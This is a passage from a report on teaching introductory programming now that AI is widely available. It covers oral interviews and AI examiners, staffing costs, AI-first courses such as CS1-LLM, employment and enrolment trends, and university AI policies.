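| Exam 1 | 2.1% higher (p = 0.091) | 2.4% higher (p = 0.078) |
| Exam 2 | 0.2% lower (p = 0.917) | 1.8% higher (p = 0.213) |

None of the differences is significant. In the least favourable comparison, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% fall to a 3% rise, so a large loss is unlikely.

The effect of the interviews alone is unknown because the teaching changed at the same time. To make room for them, the instructor cancelled one of the three weekly classes and switched to a flipped classroom, in which students watch lectures at home and do exercises in class. Unrestricted use of AI could have reduced learning while the interviews or the exercises made up for it, or none of the three may have had much effect. Some students in the earlier classes probably used AI too, despite the ban.

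A more important limitation for a first course is that neither the exams nor the interviews required students to write a program. The exams used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions on syntax, logic and tracing. A student who could read AI-written code well but couldn't write a loop might have done well on both the exams and the interviews. Utah State's results are encouraging about students' understanding of code, but they don't show whether students could write it.

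In a survey at the end of the course, 72% of students said that the course should keep the interviews, 90% said that the interviews motivated them to understand their code better, and 65% said that the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI. More students thought that their interview grades reflected their understanding than thought that their quiz or exam grades did.

A mathematics study had a similar result. *Effects of Oral Exams on Entry-Level STEM Mathematics Students* (Pampel, 2026) compared a group that had oral exams with one that had traditional assessment and found no significant difference in final scores, though the sample was small.

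### When a good explanation is misleading

Interviews can expose students who have not read their own code. One teacher at the July workshop reported that students who had done the work went straight to the right place in the program and answered within thirty seconds. The others spent the full ten minutes on the first question, searching through their submission.

Students can also prepare for an interview by studying what the AI wrote, and Akbar and colleagues record the objection that some do this well without being able to write such a program. Participants suggested having the student change the code on the spot, for example to average the even numbers instead, because a memorised explanation won't help much with that. Fifteen minutes is enough for one such change, and it would be the obvious addition to Utah State's script.

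A poor explanation can also mislead, since a student may understand her code but explain it badly. Participants found the interview easier to interpret alongside the program. A student who hands in flawless code but can't say what a variable is for looks very different from one whose confusion matches the mistakes in her unfinished program.

### The staffing arithmetic

Weekly interviews for Utah State's 96 students take

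96 × 15 minutes = 24 staff hours a week

and the same interviews for 600 students take

600 × 15 minutes = 150 staff hours a week.

Split among 11 assistants, 24 hours is a little over two hours each. The course has since grown to more than 200 students but still has 11 assistants, so their load has more than doubled. A class of 600 would need 1,800 hours of interviews over Utah State's 12 assignments, which would cost $54,000 at $30 an hour.

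These figures count only the conversation. Of the 92 students who answered a question about what they disliked, 13 said that interviews ran over, and one described an interview of about an hour and 20 minutes. *Explain Your Code* cites a course of 628 students in which two five-minute oral exams per student took about 180 staff hours, of which the conversations account for only 105. Interviews also need rooms. *Interactive orals at scale*, an article from HERDSA, an Australasian society for higher education, describes how staff had to book quiet rooms for three weeks to hold 10-minute conversations with 230 students.

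Interviewing fewer students each week is the simplest way to save staff time. *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026) describes short interviews with a sample of students during office hours. These take about 1.7 staff hours a week for a class of about 100.

| Arrangement for 600 students | Staff hours per week |
|---|---|
| Everyone, every week, 15 minutes | 150 |
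| A random tenth of the class each week, 15 minutes | 15 |
| Two five-minute exams per semester, spread over 15 weeks | About 11 |
| Short interviews with a sample, at 1.7 hours per 100 students | About 10 |

If a course calls on a random tenth of the class each week for 12 weeks, a student's chance of never being called is 0.9¹², or 28%. She still has to prepare every week because she doesn't know whether she will be called. That makes sampling a good way to get students to read their code, but a poor basis for a large part of the grade.

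Single interviews are also noisy. In the course of 628 students, the scores from each student's two oral exams correlated at only 0.34. Averaging several interviews helps. If any two interviews correlate at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k interviews as

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one interview has a reliability of r = 0.34, the average of two has a reliability of 0.51 and the average of twelve 0.86, where 1 would mean no random error. This assumes that errors are independent from week to week. If a student always gets the same harsh interviewer, averaging does not remove the effect of that harshness, so courses should rotate their interviewers.

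Students can also give each other oral exams, as *Peer oral exams* (Qi, 2023) describes in a large programming course for engineers. This saves staff time, but classmates may be lenient. For that reason, one workshop participant limits peer assessment to 40% of an assignment's grade.

### Oral exams conducted by an AI

An AI can give every student an oral exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, did this with classes of 36 and 37 students at New York University. Three language models graded each transcript separately, read one another's grades and then revised their own. Each exam cost less than a dollar.

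*Explain Your Code* describes a larger trial in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Its 247 students could use AI to write their programs. They then took 16-minute exams, typing answers to an AI examiner's three questions about specific lines of their code. The questions got harder after strong answers and easier after weak ones. One AI agent graded the code without seeing the conversation, and another graded the conversation without direct access to the code. The oral score made up 75% of the grade.

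On the third exercise, which the whole class took, oral scores correlated with students' grade averages across their degree (0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.52). Code-quality scores were almost uncorrelated with both grade averages (0.05) and oral scores (−0.07). The course's automated tests were no use for ranking students either, because at least half of every group scored 100.

The oral score therefore reflects something about the student that the code does not, though it may not be understanding of that particular program. Good students tend to write clear, full answers in any course, and longer answers earned higher scores, although adjusting for length lowered the correlation only from 0.42 to 0.35. No human examiner graded the same students, so the AI's error rate is unknown. One examination is also not enough to grade a student reliably, because students' scores on two different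 exercises correlated at 0.31, about the same as with human examiners in the course of 628 students.

An AI examiner can repeat the same mistake across a whole class. On the third exercise, the agent that graded code deducted marks in 148 of 216 reviews for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. Students' appeals revealed the error, and the course then corrected everyone's score. Staff upheld 16 of the 23 appeals at least in part, including all five that concerned the oral examination.

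AI fees came to at most $1.37 per examination. For 600 students and 12 assignments, that would be about $9,900, less than a fifth of the cost of human interviewers. The course would still need somewhere to hold the examinations. Bar-Ilan used a locked-down computer in an unattended room with cameras, and the instructor watched samples of the recordings. At 16 minutes each, 600 examinations take 160 hours of computer time, so a weekly round would need four such computers for 40 hours each.

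*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an AI examiner at the University of Illinois that holds typed conversations of about 20 minutes with students, at a median cost of $0.27. One AI agent talks to the student but does not have the reference answers, so students cannot trick it into revealing them. A second agent, hidden from the student, keeps the grading criteria and decides what to ask next.

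They tried it in an AI literacy course with 11 students, where the results did not count towards the grade. The system gave its top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, but another model grading the finished transcripts by the same rules gave it to only two. Much of the difference came from leading questions. The question "What happens when the count is zero?" reveals that zero is a special case, so a student who answers it should earn less credit than if she had raised the case herself. The system often gave full credit anyway.

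Challen and Zilles graded ten of the transcripts themselves and agreed exactly on six, so human grading did not settle which grades were right. They now plan to base the grade on a second reading of the whole transcript and to send disagreements to the instructor. They also tried the system as a supervised exam on locked-down computers, since a student at home could pass the questions to another AI.

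### What Kästner gave up

Moving marks to supervised work has a drawback, which Kästner describes from his course at Carnegie Mellon. He allows AI everywhere except in exams and no longer uses work students write at home to test their understanding. He has kept his learning goals almost unchanged, but he says this would be harder in an introductory course.

One instructor used to let students correct and resubmit some assignments for full marks, because research on teaching recommends giving them room to make mistakes. With AI, some began handing in generated work without thinking and looking only at the problems graders found. He now deducts 10% for resubmission. He also dropped written reflections, because he could not describe a good answer without giving an AI all it needed to write one.

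In class, he has seen many groups pass their discussion questions to a model. He could make them answer on paper, but that would add stress and delay feedback, so he mostly accepts the misuse for the sake of students who want to learn. He does not want to return to the system he knew as a student in Germany, where a single exam often decided the whole grade and 50 to 80% of students failed or dropped out.

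He has replaced written reflections with a 15-minute meeting with a teaching assistant after every assignment. The meeting is pass/fail and worth 20% of the assignment's points. The assistants fail quite a few students on the first attempt, but those students can try again without penalty.

This is one teacher's account of an advanced course, without a comparison of results. The loss is probably greater in CS1, where students make more mistakes and depend more on early feedback. A first course can keep some of what Kästner gave up by marking homework for feedback only and letting students retake short supervised tests.

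### Anxiety, disability, bias and long projects

Supervised assessment puts more pressure on anxious students, though Kästner replies that written exams do too. Familiarity seems to help. *Oral proficiency exams in high enrollment computer science courses* describes introductory courses where staff met each student three times a semester, and Challen and Zilles cite this work as showing that stress fell after the first exam. Workshop participants also suggested retakes and open-book exams. One participant lets students bring unlimited paper notes and writes questions that the notes alone can't answer. Frequent interviews that each count for little should frighten students less than one big exam. Utah State's course worked against this because it used to give a zero for a missed interview, but it now lets students who miss one keep up to 30% of the assignment's marks.

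Interviews can be unfair to students with speech or hearing disabilities, and to those who are less fluent in the language of the course. Formal accommodations are the usual remedy, but they need more thought for a conversation than for a written exam, where extra time is often enough. The Bar-Ilan system lets students type their answers and choose Hebrew or English, and it automatically adds three minutes for students entitled to extra time. Typing helps some students and hinders others, so a course should offer both typed and spoken answers. Utah State's researchers have not yet studied how their interviews affect disabled students.

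Examiner bias was the most common complaint at Utah State. Of the 92 students who said what they disliked, 31 mentioned that some assistants graded more harshly or asked harder questions, and three described assistants who were rude or belittling. Better training and stricter scripts should help, but would somewhat reduce the natural conversation that makes interviews useful. Kästner's free retries instead limit the harm, because a student who gets a strict assistant loses time but no marks.

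Written marking is not a reliable standard for judging interviews. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 graders marked CS1 programs with the same marking guide and showed almost no agreement. In an interview, though, the examiner also sees and hears the student, so prejudice could affect the grade in more ways. Recording interviews, where the law and the students allow it, would let a second person check disputed grades.

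Long projects are harder to replace, because no exam can show how a student designs a program over several weeks or works in a team. Courses can keep the project and examine students on it. In one software engineering course with 200 students, 10 to 15 assistants helped interview each student about their part in a team project. The assistants first sat in on interviews together to agree on standards.

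A project without such a check can give students a false picture of their progress. The teacher of a systems programming course with 700 students let them choose what to build and graded a written explanation and a short video. Failure rates on the supervised tests rose. She did not think students were cheating, and told the workshop they had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't".

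## Should beginners still learn to write code themselves?

Students who want to become programmers should still write small programs without AI, at least for the first few weeks. The evidence is indirect, because the best-documented course that starts with AI had no control group. People who only want software for their own work may do better in a separate course on directing AI, though Stanford, which offers one, still asks for a few months of programming experience.

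### When AI comes in, and for whom

CS50 is the best-known course whose approach is close to the view that students should code for themselves first. Its students write each week's problem set themselves, with hints from the Duck but from no other chatbot. A Harvard list of interviews with David Malan, who teaches the course, includes one from November 2025 on "why you should learn programming slowly". *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* cites interviews by Lau and Guo in which some instructors took a stricter view and wanted to ban AI tools, because they expected the tools to weaken students' grasp of the fundamentals.

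Annapurna Vadaparty, Leo Porter, Daniel Zingaro and their colleagues instead teach with AI from the first week. They spend less time on syntax and more on reading code, testing it and splitting problems into parts. *CS 1.5* (2026) describes a course with a similar emphasis that combines CS1 with discrete mathematics. Students discuss design and practise on large codebases, some of them faulty. Utah State, by contrast, let students use AI without changing what it expected them to learn.

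A third group wants separate courses for people who will not become programmers. Keith Schwarz teaches one at Stanford in which students build software by instructing AI. Peter Stone, chair of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, says in ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) that everybody needs some AI literacy, much as they need some mathematics. He has developed an introductory AI course for students in other subjects.

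### CS1-LLM at San Diego

Vadaparty, Padala and colleagues (2024), in *CS1-LLM*, describe a ten-week Python course for people with no programming experience. About 550 students took it at the University of California San Diego in autumn 2023, and two-thirds of them were not computing majors. The students began using GitHub Copilot in the first week.

The new course put less weight on syntax and writing code from scratch, and gave more time to testing and debugging. It added prompt writing and decomposition, which means dividing a large problem into functions small enough for an LLM to write. Students still had to trace, explain and modify code. In lectures, the instructor showed faulty answers from Copilot, and students looked for the error or wrote a test that would expose it. For example, if Copilot had left the zero check out of the averaging function, a good test would have been [-3].

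Students also completed three open-ended projects with Copilot's help. They wrote a program to answer a question about a dataset they chose, made a collage from filtered images, and built a text-based game or a simulation of one. With each project, they handed in a diagram of their functions and a five-minute video, most of which had to explain how one function worked.

The projects counted for only 10% of the course grade. Exam questions without Copilot counted for about half, but few of those marks required students to write programs. The final exam was worth 25% of the course grade, and four unaided coding tasks made up 15% of its marks, or just under 4% of the course grade. The earlier exams also had some small coding questions.

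To find out whether students had learned the basics, the team included seven questions from an older international study of CS1 courses, five on tracing code and two on explaining it. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* reports that the San Diego students scored about the same as the international average on six questions and 11% better on the seventh, which involved describing the purpose of a loop in plain English.

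This result is reassuring about reading code, but it is a comparison with averages from other universities. If San Diego's students were stronger than average to begin with, they could have learned less and still scored the same. None of the seven questions required students to write a program, the skill most likely to suffer in a course that puts less weight on writing code. Vadaparty and colleagues give only an impression, without numbers, that students did "slightly lower" than in past years at writing code from scratch.

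In the end-of-course survey, 59% of students said that Copilot had helped them learn programming concepts. But a quarter of those who answered wrote that they relied on it too much, and one said, "I know people who can't code because of co-pilot." The researchers note that it would be strange to feel overreliant on a debugger, and suggest that students felt this way about Copilot partly because most exams excluded it. But a debugger doesn't write the program, so these students had more reason to worry about relying on Copilot.

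The team also found that Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students scored 8.4 points lower than other students with similar backgrounds on exams, which mostly measured what students could do alone. Project grades showed no significant gap, and the team sees this contrast as an argument for such projects. But nearly everyone got high project marks, which leaves little room for a gap to appear, and Copilot may have written much of the code.

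After this first run, the designers recommended letting students write small programs on their own before introducing the LLM. They also planned to label every homework question as one to do with or without AI. These changes bring CS1-LLM closer to the courses that start without AI. The designers' advice to delay AI is more persuasive because they have some stake in teaching with it. Porter and Zingaro wrote the course's textbook on programming with AI, and Google helped fund the work.

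A department that adopts this kind of course also has to adjust the next one. San Diego's second course teaches Java, and the team warns that students may struggle if later teachers assume they have had as much practice as earlier students did.

### A 45-minute lesson in prompting

Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, tested how much people can learn about directing AI in one class period. Their participants were engineering students, mostly in their first year, and few were taking a programming course. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to a 45-minute lesson on either writing prompts or tracing Python code, and analysed results from 55 students.

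The prompting lesson taught students to state what a function takes as input, what it should return and how it gets from one to the other, and then to add an example. A prompt for the averaging function might read:

*Write a Python function that takes a list of numbers and returns the average of the positive ones, or 0 if there are none. For example, [4, -2, 8] should give 6.*

Students tried eight small problems before and after the lesson. For each one, they saw only sample inputs and outputs, so they couldn't copy a description of the problem into the prompt. They had to work out the rule and describe it to an LLM, whose code then had to pass a set of tests.

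Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 after the tracing lesson. The difference is about three-quarters of a problem on the eight-problem test (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 1.53, p = 0.056), so the prompting lesson probably helped, but the study is too small to be sure. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since only the prompting group had worked on problems of this kind. The lead researcher also taught every session, and the study did not test the students again later.

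Students' confidence in using LLMs for programming rose by 3.5 points on a ten-point scale after the prompting lesson and by 2.2 after the tracing lesson, a significant difference. But the prompting group still lost more than 40% of the marks on the second test, so a short lesson may leave people more confident than their results justify.

### Stanford's courses for a general audience

Stanford introduced two longer courses in autumn 2026. Goldberg (2026), in *Stanford offers new courses in AI prompting and vibecoding*, reports that one of them, CS193T, "Thinking with AI", has no prerequisites and teaches students to apply AI to work they already do. Students compared three leading models in one assignment, and in another had models infer details of a person's life from samples of that person's writing.

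CS193V, "Effective Vibecoding", is closer to a programming course. Vibecoding means having an LLM write software without reviewing the code. Schwarz told Goldberg that his version of the course "doesn't involve reading or writing code", but that students need some understanding of the technology to judge what a program will cost, how easy it will be to maintain and whether it works. The only prerequisite is Stanford's first programming course or a few months of similar experience.

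Students can check some of what a program does without reading its code. A student who has built a booking page for a sports club can make a booking and see whether it appears. She is less likely to notice if any visitor can download the members' addresses, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Checking a program's behaviour may be enough for a tool that only she uses, but if the software holds other people's data, she needs to understand more about how it works or ask someone who does.

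Neither course has published results. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), which proposes a similar change for physics students, says that its field has no controlled studies of students learning through coding agents. Teachers in that field are adapting as they go.

### Can people supervise code they could not write?

The main argument for teaching beginners to write code is that they will need the skill to supervise AI. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* argues that students used to develop and test their understanding by producing code, and that AI now gives them fewer chances to do so at a time when they need that understanding to check AI's work.

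Beginners have trouble checking AI code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) found that CS1 students struggled more to understand code from an LLM than plain-language descriptions of what the code should do. The students were unfamiliar with the LLM's coding style, overestimated how often its code was correct and did not know enough programming. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study had more experience, but they also did worst on debugging questions after working with AI.

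Coding agents make the problem worse. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), students used agents to build larger systems than they could have written by hand. They could rarely explain or modify the result, and they met the course's target for program size partly with code that did nothing. The researchers recommend basing targets on what the software does rather than its size, and grading the specifications students write, the reviews they do and the code they can explain.

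These studies show that supervisors need to understand code, but not that they must write code to gain that understanding. Students in the CS1-LLM study traced code about as well as the international average after a course that put less emphasis on writing it. In the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, children who generated code with AI and then modified it by hand did no worse on later tests. Reading and modifying code may teach beginners much of what they would learn by writing it.

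AI mistakes have become a weaker reason for CS1 students to learn to check AI code. CS1-LLM cited research showing that Copilot made mistakes, but the chatbots in the Tartu tests mostly outscored the average student, and an agent can run its own code and fix the errors it finds. A beginner today may work through many exercises before the AI gets one wrong. Teachers who want students to practise finding faults will increasingly have to put faults in the code themselves.

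Writing code still has the practical advantage of showing learners what they understand. A student can read the ten lines of the averaging function without noticing that she doesn't know where the division belongs, but she will soon find out if she has to write them herself. Small unaided exercises take little time, and a course can include them without banning AI from the larger projects.

### If professionals mostly specify and check

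The argument for changing the first course is that programmers now spend less time writing code. In *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, Alenezi (2026) reviews research on software development and concludes that the work is moving towards specifying what a program should do, delegating it to AI agents and checking the result. He argues that a course built around unaided coding prepares students for a shrinking part of the job. The NUS–Google white paper also recommends more teaching of system design and verification, and suggests teaching formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, earlier than most degrees do.

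AI is now part of ordinary programming work. GitHub Copilot had more than 20 million users by July 2025, and coding agents have since taken on whole tasks. But teachers can't work out what beginners should practise from how much code AI writes at a company, even if it writes all of it. Nearly all the experienced programmers who now direct agents learned by writing code themselves, so teachers can't infer from their success whether a beginner could skip that stage.

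Specifying a program is also harder than it sounds. Alenezi describes a study of beginners' failed prompts in which replacing everyday words with the correct technical terms hardly helped. Success depended on whether the prompt contained enough information, such as the inputs, the outputs and the unusual cases. In the averaging function, the phrase "or 0 if there are none" matters more than technical vocabulary. A student who has watched her own version crash on [-3] has a good reason to remember that case, although the prompting experiment suggests that students can also learn to include such cases directly.

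Students who use agents don't necessarily practice writing specifications either. In *Is This Code Mine?*, the agents wrote most of the specifications that were meant to keep students in control. To teach this skill, a course has to require students to write specifications themselves, just as courses now have to require them to write their own code.

Alenezi still wants courses to preserve basic understanding, because he thinks people cannot supervise work they do not understand. The 2026 proposals therefore disagree mainly about how much code beginners need to write, and less about whether they need to understand it. Alenezi acknowledges that his framework is not based on original data, and the white paper reports workshop participants' views, so neither establishes how much writing is enough.

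### Entry-level jobs

Employment data show that young people are having a harder time in jobs where AI can do much of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work an LLM could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The gap is therefore

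1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

so employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused all of the employment gap for young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the paper, says they cannot yet answer the question of cause definitively. But the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, so AI is a plausible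 part of the explanation.

These figures are even less decisive for a first programming course. The gap remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations, so it is not specific to programmers. The data also do not record how anyone learned to code. One could argue from the same 19% that students need deeper programming skills to compete for fewer jobs, or that they should spend the time learning to direct AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This does not necessarily favour writing code by hand, because students can also gain practice by directing agents.

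### Fewer computer science students

Computer science enrolment in the US has fallen sharply after years of growth. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) gives the latest figures, which may change when the final count comes out in January. The Computing Research Association, whose members include university departments, counts new students separately.

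| US measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Computer and information science, four-year colleges, autumn 2025 | −8.1% |
| Same, spring 2026 | −8.4% |
| Same, autumn 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% |
| New computer science majors, bachelor's level, 2025 | −12.9% |
| All computer science majors, bachelor's level, 2025 | −4.1% |

The figure for autumn 2025 comes from the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*, and the one for spring 2026 from the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). Together, the two autumn falls would leave computer science enrolment at four-year colleges almost a fifth lower than in 2024. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% in autumn 2026, so a general shortage of students does not explain the drop.

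Graduation figures lag behind enrollment. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* counted a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees in computer science, earned by students who had enrolled during the boom. Many of these graduates are now looking for the entry-level jobs that younger students are worried about.

According to Fortune (2026), economists at Goldman Sachs found that computer science and computer programming both lost more than a tenth of their students in 2025–26, while engineering and healthcare grew by about 3% on average. They think AI explains the change, with students moving away from the subjects most exposed to it. Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, also found a fall in enrolment, using records of more than 50 million course sections, but The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports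 that he treats it as a warning sign, not as proof that AI was responsible.

Computer science teachers offer other explanations. Loren Terveen of the University of Minnesota told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2025) that students were reacting to heavily publicised layoffs at technology companies. According to a May 2026 headline on Malan's list, he called the dip part of an "ebb and flow" that existed before AI. A fall this large has happened before. *Further Declines in Computer Science, but Turnaround May Be on the Horizon* (Schaffhauser, 2008) reports that the number of new majors at US research departments halved between 2000 and 2007, from 15,958 to 7,915.

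Some students have also moved to neighbouring subjects. Government Technology reports that a fifth of recent applications to San Diego's undergraduate computing programmes were for its new AI major. Berkeley officials said that data science and similar degrees may account for some of the change, according to TechSpot. The Computing Research Association lists visa problems among the likely causes at master's level.

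AI probably accounts for some of the fall, but the enrolment figures do not show how much. A student who avoids computer science because of layoffs may blame AI for those layoffs, whether or not it caused them. Students' fear of AI could explain the Goldman pattern, but so could a general loss of confidence in technology jobs.

The fall affects the first course mainly by changing who takes it. Northwestern University doubled its computer science staff during the boom, and ABC News reports that those staff now teach more students from other subjects. A department in this position has enough staff to run separate courses, one where future programmers write code themselves and one where everyone else learns to direct AI. It should make switching between them easy, because a music student who starts by vibecoding a drum machine may later want to know how it works.

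## How do institutions decide what AI use to allow?

At most universities, the instructor of a programming course decides what AI students may use. The university sets broader rules on misconduct, privacy and approved software, but seldom explains how they apply to code. School districts decide more centrally. In September 2026, for example, New York City and Los Angeles each restricted AI for hundreds of thousands of pupils.

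### Who decides what

Ho, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Silent on Code?*, examined the public AI guidance of 13 polytechnics and 14 research universities in Canada. At 25 of the 27, the instructor decides, but the institutions differ on what applies if the instructor has not given permission:

| Default | Polytechnics (13) | Research universities (14) |
|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited unless the instructor permits it | 8 | 4 |
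| No default | 4 | 9 |
| Not specified | 1 | 1 |

A university's default rule on AI matters most to students whose course outline doesn't mention AI. The University of Toronto prohibits AI by default, so a student in such a course could break the rules by asking a chatbot about an error message. McGill tells staff and students to assume nothing about whether AI is allowed, so a student there would have to ask the teacher.

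Eight of the institutions had a formal policy that names AI, and the rest relied on guidelines. Twelve institutions mentioned code, usually in a list of things AI can produce. None named an AI coding assistant or gave substantive guidance on how to credit generated code or assess programming. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, found and classified the documents under the researchers' direction. No one independently repeated the classification, so any small differences between the two groups deserve little weight.

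Departments are the obvious place to fill this gap, and 17 of the 27 institutions expect programmes to adapt the rules to their subject, but few departments seem to do so. For *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design*, Lau, Boroojeni and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 computing instructors, mostly in the United States. Nearly all said that neither their department nor their university told them what to allow. One called the result "the wild west" for students. Another has to keep telling students that using ChatGPT is not cheating in her class, because other classes forbid it. If a department set one rule for every section of CS1, it would remove some of this confusion, and the CS2 teacher would know how the students had learned.

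Many instructors don't know of any institutional or departmental policy on students' use of AI. In 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, surveyed programming instructors in 49 countries. *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report* (Gordon, Denny and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of 712 respondents had such a policy, 39% had none and 16% were unsure.

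A few of those policies allow AI for up to 20 or 25% of the work, a limit that would be hard to apply to a program. In the ten-line averaging function from the first section, the check for a count of zero takes two lines, or 20%. A student who had a chatbot write only those two lines would be within the limit, even though the lines handle the case beginners are most likely to miss.

A university can also take part of the decision away from instructors. One of Lau and colleagues' interviewees teaches in New Zealand under a "two-lane" policy. In supervised assessments, instructors set the AI rules. In unsupervised ones, such as take-home programming exercises, students may use any tool, and instructors can't forbid it. The interviewee supports the policy because it matches what a university can enforce. Under this policy, an instructor couldn't ban outside chatbots for homework, as CS50 does.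 The University of Sydney similarly divides assessments into secure and open ones.

### Four rules for one assignment

Universities often let instructors choose from several AI policies. Of the roughly 116 US institutions covered in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024), 56% offered sample syllabus wording, often in three versions that embrace, limit or prohibit AI.

Suppose a student is working on the week's assignment, the averaging function, at eleven at night. She has indented the last line too far, so her function returns None for [4, -2, 8].

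**No AI.** A course could write: *You may not use generative AI for any part of this assignment. Switch off AI suggestions in your editor.* A student who obeys has to trace the code by hand or wait for a teaching assistant, and she gets the practice the assignment is for. The second sentence of the rule is necessary because AI is now built into ordinary software. *To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with an instructor who has to show students how to turn off the assistant in Google Colab, a website for running Python, because it otherwise offers them the answer as they type. Many search engines also now put an AI-written answer above the results. A teacher can enforce this rule in a supervised room but not at home, where it mainly restrains honest students.

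Some courses allow only their own AI tutor. CS50 calls it "unreasonable (i.e., academically dishonest)" to use other AI software that suggests or completes answers or lines of code, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, though individual courses can make exceptions. A student can ask the Duck, CS50's tutor, why her function returns None, and should get a question about the last line instead of a corrected program. The rule is clear, because she needs to know only which tool she is using, and it gives everyone the same help for free. It is no easier to enforce than a ban, but students have less reason to break it if the tutor is good enough. One of Lau and colleagues' interviewees built a chatbot for his course and found that students preferred commercial ones.

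**AI with disclosure.** Ho and colleagues suggest the wording "Mark AI-assisted code with a comment naming the tool". *Comparing Alternative AI Syllabus Policies for Teaching Introductory Statistical Computing* (Bussberg, Doehler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a statistics course, where students may use AI or other web resources for coding assignments, but not in exams, and must disclose it. The student can paste her function into ChatGPT, copy the corrected version and add a comment such as `# ChatGPT fixed the indentation of the last line`. This helps her teacher see where she got stuck. However, a classmate who generates all ten lines and discloses it has also followed the rule, but may have learned nothing. A course that wants to prevent this has to specify which uses are allowed as well as which ones students must report.

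Disclosure also depends on trust. Gu and colleagues cite research in which students were unsure what they could admit without being penalized. If graders take marks off only the students who disclose AI use in a comment, the class will soon stop writing those comments. One instructor Gu and colleagues interviewed found that students became much more willing to admit AI use after she talked about it openly in lectures.

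**Free use with later verification.** A course could write: *You may use any AI tool. On Friday you will explain and change your program in a supervised quiz, which carries most of the marks.* A student may have an agent write the whole function, but on Friday she has to change it to average the even numbers instead. The teacher can enforce this rule because it restricts only what students do during the quiz. The check takes staff time, especially if it is an interview, and a student who misjudges her own understanding finds out only on Friday. Free use also favours students who pay for better tools. In the survey by Lau and colleagues, 78% of respondents agreed that unequal access to paid AI could create or worsen disparities, yet none of the instructors they interviewed had separate rules for paid and free tools.

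| Rule for homework | Clarity | Enforceability | Fairness | Fit with learning to write code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | High, if it covers editors and search | Low | Low: rewards students who ignore it | High for those who obey |
| Course tutor only | High | Low | Same tool for all, but rewards students who ignore it | High, if the tutor withholds solutions |
| AI with disclosure | Medium | Low | Depends on how graders treat honesty | Low unless it limits the kind of help |
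| Free use, then a check | High | High | Good, if free tools are adequate | Depends on whether the check includes writing code |

The rules also combine well. A CS1 course that bases most of its grade on supervised tasks without AI could recommend its own AI tutor for homework without having to enforce that recommendation. Banning AI on graded take-home work is the hardest of these arrangements to defend, because some of the marks go to students who break the ban.

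### From bans to narrower rules

*From "Ban It Till We Understand It" to "Resistance is Futile"* (Lau and Guo, 2023) reports interviews with 20 instructors of first and second programming courses in nine countries, held in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. All 20 brought up cheating before the interviewers mentioned it. Fourteen were already changing their courses that term. Seven gave exams more weight, four had written bans into their course outlines, and three showed students what the tools could and couldn't do. One opponent of bans said a ban "would be impossible to enforce."

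The instructors disagreed about the longer term. Some wanted to resist AI in first courses, and one compared it to a power tool that novices should not touch until they have worked with hand tools. Others wanted to teach with it because students would use it in their jobs. The two groups overlapped. For example, one instructor who had just banned AI was open to allowing it once he had time to redesign the course.

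Many of the resisters had hoped to write "AI-proof" assignments, for example by building them on thousands of lines of the course's own code. Gordon and colleagues compared their 2025 survey with the 2023 interviews and found a distinct shift away from this approach. Of the teachers who answered each question, 64% had changed how they teach and 68% how they assess, most often by holding more exams in person. They still worried most about students becoming dependent on technology (87%), followed by cheating (72%).

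Chirikov (2026), in *How Instructors Regulate AI in College*, used a language model to classify 31,692 course outlines from a large public university in Texas. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), the share of AI policies concerned with academic integrity fell from 63% in spring 2023 to 49% in autumn 2025, while the share requiring students to credit AI rose from 1% to 29%. Among policies that mentioned coding or technical work, 20% banned AI for it, compared with 79% for drafting and revising text.

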